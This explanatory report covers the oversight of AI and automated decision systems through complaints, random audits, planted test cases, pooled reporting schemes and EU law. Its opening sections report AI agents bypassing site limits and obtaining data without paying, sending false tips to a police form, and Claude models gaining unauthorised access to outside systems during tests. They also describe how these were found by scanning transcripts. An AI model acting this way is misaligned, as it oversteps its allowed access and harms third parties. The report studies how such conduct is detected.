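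Users often want an agent to be persistent. If an agent obtains data without paying for it, its user may be pleased and the data's owner may never find out. A thumbs-up would then reward the agent for harming someone else, much as it can reward a chatbot for flattery. In Anthropic's cases, the company was itself the user and had its own reasons to look for misbehaviour, but a customer whose task is finished has much less reason to look for it.

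Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, and Fortune reports that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, adds that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company withheld the names of the organisations, partly because they asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable, but it makes it harder for operators of similar websites to recognise the same problem in their own records.

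People also send false tips to the police, and these reports don't show whether AI agents do so more often. But a person hired to try out web forms would probably realise that they shouldn't practise on a murder inquiry's tip form, and the police could question anyone who did.

### Searching the records without a complaint

A developer can notice errors before outsiders do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

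Anthropic identified three of the incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The scan missed another set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic came across those in August while gathering records to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident from January, about seven months earlier.

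The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Unlike ratings, this kind of search can find harm that no user or outsider has reported. But its results depend on what the developer looks for, and the first scan shows that it can miss a whole group of records. Claude also reviewed transcripts of Claude models, so it may have overlooked behaviour that it tends not to regard as a problem. The transcripts came largely from Anthropic's own testing and training. When a customer runs an agent, the developer may not keep a full record or have permission to search it, and the people the agent deals with may be the only ones able to notice a mistake.

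## Using complaints and feedback to oversee AI systems

Complaints can reveal faults that an AI system's operator didn't test for. ChatGPT users posted examples of flattery, which OpenAI's launch tests didn't cover, and an Australian who had kept her payslips could show that Centrelink's income averaging had produced a debt she didn't owe. A complaint can also get a single decision corrected or prompt a regulator to investigate.

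Complaints can't show how often a system is wrong, or that it is safe, because they leave out everyone who said nothing. To learn about those people's cases, somebody has to check decisions that nobody contested.

Using complaints to oversee an AI system requires someone whose job is to look for patterns across them, not just answer each one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that human oversight has to be deliberate, with named people who have the training and authority to step in. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report helps one patient, but finding out that the software has become less accurate over several months requires someone to review many patients' cases together. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital compliance officer uses patients' reports to order that a model be retrained.

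### Auditing decisions that nobody contested

The invented automated office from the opening section makes 100,000 decisions. People contest 950 of them, and reviewers uphold 500 of the complaints. The manager therefore knows of 500 errors but not how many of the 99,050 uncontested decisions are wrong. She can estimate that number with an audit in which experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of 1,000 uncontested cases again.

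If they find 96 wrong decisions in the sample of 1,000, the estimated error rate is 9.6%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.096 × 0.904 ÷ 1,000), or 1.8 percentage points.

| | Best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested decisions that are wrong | 9.6% | 7.8% to 11.4% |
| Uncontested errors | 9,500 | 7,700 to 11,300 |
| All errors, including the 500 upheld complaints | 10,000 | 8,200 to 11,800 |
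| Share of all errors that complaints caught | 5% | 4% to 6% |

Even at the favourable end of the range, complaints missed about 94% of the errors. An agency that made ten million decisions could get nearly the same precision from a sample of 1,000, because the margin of error depends mainly on sample size.

The estimate assumes that the auditors are always right. If they wrongly faulted 3% of sound decisions and missed no real errors, the true error rate among uncontested decisions would be 6.8% instead of 9.6%. Auditors' mistakes distort the estimate more when real errors are rare. In a system that gets 1% of cases wrong, auditors who fault 2% of sound decisions would report about 30 errors in 1,000 cases, but about 20 of those decisions would be sound.

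Auditors can also repeat the system's mistake. An auditor who checked Robodebt debts against the tax office's totals would have confirmed the averages, because the evidence of a mistake was in payslips that Centrelink did not have. An auditor may therefore have to contact the affected person. Auditors should reach their own decision before they see the computer's, so that automation bias doesn't lead them to agree with it.

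Random samples are poor at finding faults that affect few people. If a bug in the automated office harms 50 people, there is a 61% chance that an audit sample of 1,000 includes none of them (0.99 to the power of 50). If each of the 50 has only a 5% chance of complaining, there is still a 92% chance that at least one will, although somebody then has to recognise that complaint as unusual among 950 others.

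An audit can also show which other decisions to check. If 60 of the 96 errors came from one rule about irregular income, the office could search all its files for cases where the software applied that rule. It might then correct about 5,900 decisions without waiting for anyone to complain.

### Planting cases with known answers

An organisation can also test its system with cases whose right answers it already knows, as researchers did when they uploaded test videos to YouTube. Submitting two job applications that differ only in the name can reveal bias that neither applicant could have seen. An organisation can test the people around the system in the same way. When New York's auditors phoned the city's helpline with complaints about hiring tools, they learned that most such calls never reached the right department.

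Planted errors can help estimate how many real errors people miss. If a hospital put 200 mistakes into AI-written draft notes and doctors caught 50, their detection rate would be 25%. If they caught 250 real errors in the same period, the drafts probably contained about 1,000 (250 ÷ 0.25), so the doctors missed about 750. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. They might not be, for example if a tester invents symptoms more often than she leaves out allergies. The hospital would also have to remove every planted error before it reached a patient's record.

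Planted cases have an obvious limit, which is that testers plant only the faults they have thought of.

### Comparing complaints across groups and over time

An organisation can learn more from its complaints by looking at who sends them. Suppose members of an ethnic minority receive 25,000 of the automated office's decisions and account for 200 of the 500 upheld complaints. Complaints are then upheld about 0.8% of the decisions they receive, compared with 0.4% for everyone else. The system may make more mistakes about the minority, or its members may be more likely to contest the mistakes it makes.

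The office could estimate how much of the difference the second explanation can account for. If it has good reason to think that members of the minority are at most 1.5 times as likely as other people to contest an error, then their doubled rate of upheld complaints means that their error rate is at least a third higher (2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33). An algorithm in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar assumption about how much reporting rates can differ. The conclusion depends on this assumption, which an audit that samples the minority separately could check. Equal rates of upheld complaints can also hide unequal error rates. If the minority were half as likely to contest an error, its error rate would be twice as high.

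An organisation may need data on ethnicity to make these comparisons, and EU law treats such data as sensitive. An amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 lets organisations that build or use AI systems process this data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the amendment doesn't require them to look for bias.

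A change in the number of complaints per decision can reveal a faulty update, but frequent checks raise the risk of false alarms. An office that tested each week's complaints separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, would have a 93% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95 to the power of 52). Dai and her co-authors therefore use a sequential test, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm low however often the organisation checks the reports.

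### Pooling individual reports

Dai and colleagues propose a scheme they call aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a specific AI system report experiences they think were harmful. The organisation running the scheme analyses the reports together as they come in and acts when it finds certain patterns.

The main model for Dai and colleagues is VAERS, the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Its staff look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, since any single illness could be a coincidence. After the first Covid-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think regulators could have found this sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex from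 the start.

Dai and colleagues contrast the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond, and academics have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from these findings. This is weak evidence that there was none, because an agency doesn't always say what prompted an investigation.

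Most existing schemes for reporting AI problems don't analyze many reports about the same system together. Public incident databases collect news stories about all kinds of AI, so they rarely contain enough cases about one system to show how it behaves. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, usually lead a developer to fix each fault separately. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues published a worksheet and a sample procedure for disclosing AI flaws. Dai and colleagues propose building on that work by also analyzing many reports together.

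What a reporting scheme can achieve depends on who runs it. OpenAI could combine reports about ChatGPT with its own records and withdraw a bad update, but it could also ignore or conceal what it found. A hospital that buys an AI scribe can't rewrite the software, but it can warn its doctors and press the supplier for a fix. A charity has no inside information, but it can go to the press or support a lawsuit. FairFare, which gathers pay data from rideshare drivers, produced statistics that helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

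Dai and colleagues address two main objections. The first is that reports may be too biased to use, because some people will try to manipulate the scheme and many others will never hear of it. They reply that researchers in other fields have already developed ways to estimate and correct for uneven reporting, and that only a working scheme can show how serious the problem is for AI. The second objection is that nobody will act on the findings. Mozilla used volunteers' reports to show that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos that people regretted watching, but YouTube never said whether it had changed anything as a result. Independent projects also tend to run out of money. Dai and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee that anyone will act on the findings or that funding will last.

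Dai and colleagues answer the first objection better than the second. Statistical methods can make biased reports more useful, but they can't make a company publish the reports or act on them. Dai and colleagues also know of no scheme for AI in mainstream use that meets their full definition, so the case for such schemes rests largely on vaccines, aviation and a few small projects.

### Complaints about a Dutch city's welfare software

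Some organisations may not pool even the complaints they already receive. In a Dutch city, a program called Avola applies welfare eligibility rules and makes a recommendation to a caseworker, who makes the final decision. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with eight people from the city, ombudsman offices and civil society groups to examine how the city oversees the program.

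The city passes each complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. According to the city's assessment of how Avola might affect people's rights, it did not track error rates because errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The researchers concluded that the city may handle complaints one at a time and never analyse them together, in which case nobody would ask Avola's developer to correct a systematic fault.

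This is an inference from documents and interviews, and de Troya and colleagues did not find a fault that the city had missed. The developer may also test Avola more thoroughly than the assessment shows. But the city can't know that errors are marginal if it doesn't count them. If a faulty rule led to 60 complaints a year and the city divided them among 40 people, most caseworkers would see one or two and could reasonably treat each as a one-off. The city could prevent this with little effort by recording which rule each complaint concerns.

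The city publishes a register of its algorithms, but the entry for Avola recorded only that officials had carried out the required assessments, not what they found. A member of an ombudsman's staff said such a register gives "the illusion of explanatory power". Participants from civil society groups pointed out that the register mentioned the city's own complaints procedure but left out the ombudsman, the courts and the data protection authority.

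### Data protection rights

Someone in the EU who suspects that a decision about her was wrong can start by asking the organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which may reveal a wrong entry. The General Data Protection Regulation gives her this right. Under Article 22 of the regulation, an organisation may generally let a computer alone make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or she has explicitly agreed. If the organisation relies on a contract or her agreement, it must let her contest the decision, give her side and have a human look at the case.

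A company can try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign each decision, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan. Article 22 still doesn't apply if an employee gives real weight to other evidence.

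Some countries go further when the decision maker is a public body. Ferrari Zumbini reports in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that French authorities must tell people when they have used automated processing in a decision and, if asked, explain the rules the system follows. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court gave Civio, a non-profit organisation, access to the source code of a program that decides who qualifies for a welfare subsidy. An outside expert who can read the code may find a wrong rule before anyone complains. Reading the code works well for programs that apply fixed rules, but the code of a machine-learning model reveals little about why it rejected someone.

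Rights like these can remain theoretical. China's privacy law also gives people a right to information about automated decisions, but Ferrari Zumbini found no case in which a citizen had used the courts to obtain information about a public authority's algorithm.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act covers some decisions that a person signs, if they are based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system. This category includes many systems used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. The main rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

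| Provision | What it requires or allows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 26) | Organisations must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation (Article 86) | An affected person can ask how the system was used and for the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, though perhaps without effect until December 2027 |
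| Complaints (Article 85) | Anyone can report a suspected breach of the Act to a market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026 |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Companies that provide high-risk systems must report serious incidents | 2 August 2026, though perhaps without effect until December 2027 |

Lawmakers postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but kept the original dates for explanations and incident reports, which leaves both in doubt. A person who asks for an explanation in 2026 may be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

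Many systems will be exempt for longer. A hiring tool that was on the market before December 2027 doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly, and the same exemption covers copies of that model the company sells later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging. Article 22 of the data protection regulation has no such exclusion.

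Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the wording of the new right to "clear and meaningful explanations" for people who believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation has to be good enough for a consumer to challenge the decision effectively, which a description of the software's general purpose would not be. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that the right is likely to have limited practical impact, partly because data protection law already contains a similar one.

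The right to complain to an authority is broader in that organisations can use it as well as individuals. A union could report a hiring tool on behalf of applicants who had never heard of it. But according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, the authority only has to take complaints into account in its work. Article 85 does not oblige it to reopen the complainant's own case. It was also hard to know where to complain in much of the EU in summer 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum listed only five countries that had formally told the Commission their contact point, and three more whose choice was not yet final.

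Incident reports come from the companies that provide AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after it or the organisation using the system becomes aware of it. It has ten days if someone has died, and two if the breach is widespread. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This could stop suppliers from replacing a chatbot's model before anyone investigates its errors.

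Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a hiring tool unlawfully screened out older people, that might therefore count as a serious incident. But nobody could detect the pattern from one rejected application, and the time limit for reporting does not start until the provider or the employer knows about it. A company that never pools its complaints or audits its decisions may not find anything to report.

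### Complaints written with AI

Chatbots are making complaint figures harder to interpret just as regulators prepare to rely on them. The surges that Schmitz, Hammond and Chan collected, including the one in German social courts, suggest but don't prove that AI is raising the number of claims.

The effect on oversight depends on who the additional complainants are. Suppose chatbots lead four times as many people with correct decisions to complain to the automated office and change nothing else. Complaints rise from 950 to 2,300, but only 500 are justified, as before. If the office can review only 950 a year and takes them in order of arrival, it will uphold about 200. About 300 people would then miss out on a correction they would have received before.

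If chatbots instead doubled complaints about right and wrong decisions alike, the office would receive 1,900 complaints and could uphold 1,000. That would be an improvement if the office hired enough reviewers. A yearly audit doesn't depend on how many people complain, so it would help distinguish a change in complaints from a change in accuracy. If complaints double and the audit still finds about 9.6% of uncontested decisions wrong, the system has probably not become less accurate.

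Chatbots also affect comparisons between groups. In the Legal Ombudsman's survey, younger people were much more likely than older people to use AI for complaints. An organisation might therefore see complaints from young people rise and wrongly conclude that its system had begun to treat them worse.

When strangers described the same odd fault in similar words, this used to be good evidence that the fault was real. Now they may just have used the same chatbot, and software that sorts complaints by wording could group ones that share only the chatbot's style. Reviewers can avoid this by comparing facts they can check, such as the date of a decision or the income figure it used. A chatbot that asked for these facts before drafting a complaint would make complaints easier to pool than they were before people used chatbots to write them.

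Organisations may respond with fees or longer forms, but these would also deter people with good cases. They may instead use AI to pick out the complaints worth reading. If so, staff should read a random sample of the rest, because otherwise nobody will notice when the software wrongly dismisses a complaint.

### The case for and against relying on complaints

Reviewers find errors much faster by looking into complaints than by checking decisions at random. In the automated office, reviewing 950 complaints turns up 500 errors, while auditing 1,000 uncontested decisions, which takes about as much work, turns up 96. An organisation with few staff that wants to correct as many errors as possible should review complaints first.

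Complaints also come from people whom the organisation doesn't control. Australian officials could withhold legal advice from the Ombudsman, but they couldn't stop recipients from comparing a debt with their own payslips. Dai and colleagues also argue on political grounds that people should be able to object to an AI system for as long as it is in use, much as a government needs the continuing consent of its citizens. The comparison is imperfect, because rejected job applicants can't remove a hiring tool the way voters can remove a government. The argument still gives a reason to hear complaints even when an audit would measure errors better.

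The strongest argument against relying on complaints is that it leaves much of the work of finding and proving errors to the people affected, who may be ill, poor or afraid of losing their income. Robodebt recipients had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, and Alan Bates and his staff made hundreds of calls to the Post Office's helpline. An organisation also benefits if complaining is difficult, because fewer complaints make its figures look better. And although complaints come from outside the organisation, it usually decides whether to believe them.

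An organisation's audits of itself can fail for similar reasons. New York's consumer department, for example, missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors found at the same companies. Complaints are a partial check on such audits. Upheld complaints alone show that at least 0.5% of the automated office's decisions were wrong, so if its own auditors reported an overall error rate of 0.2%, anyone who could see both figures would know that the auditors' figure was too low.
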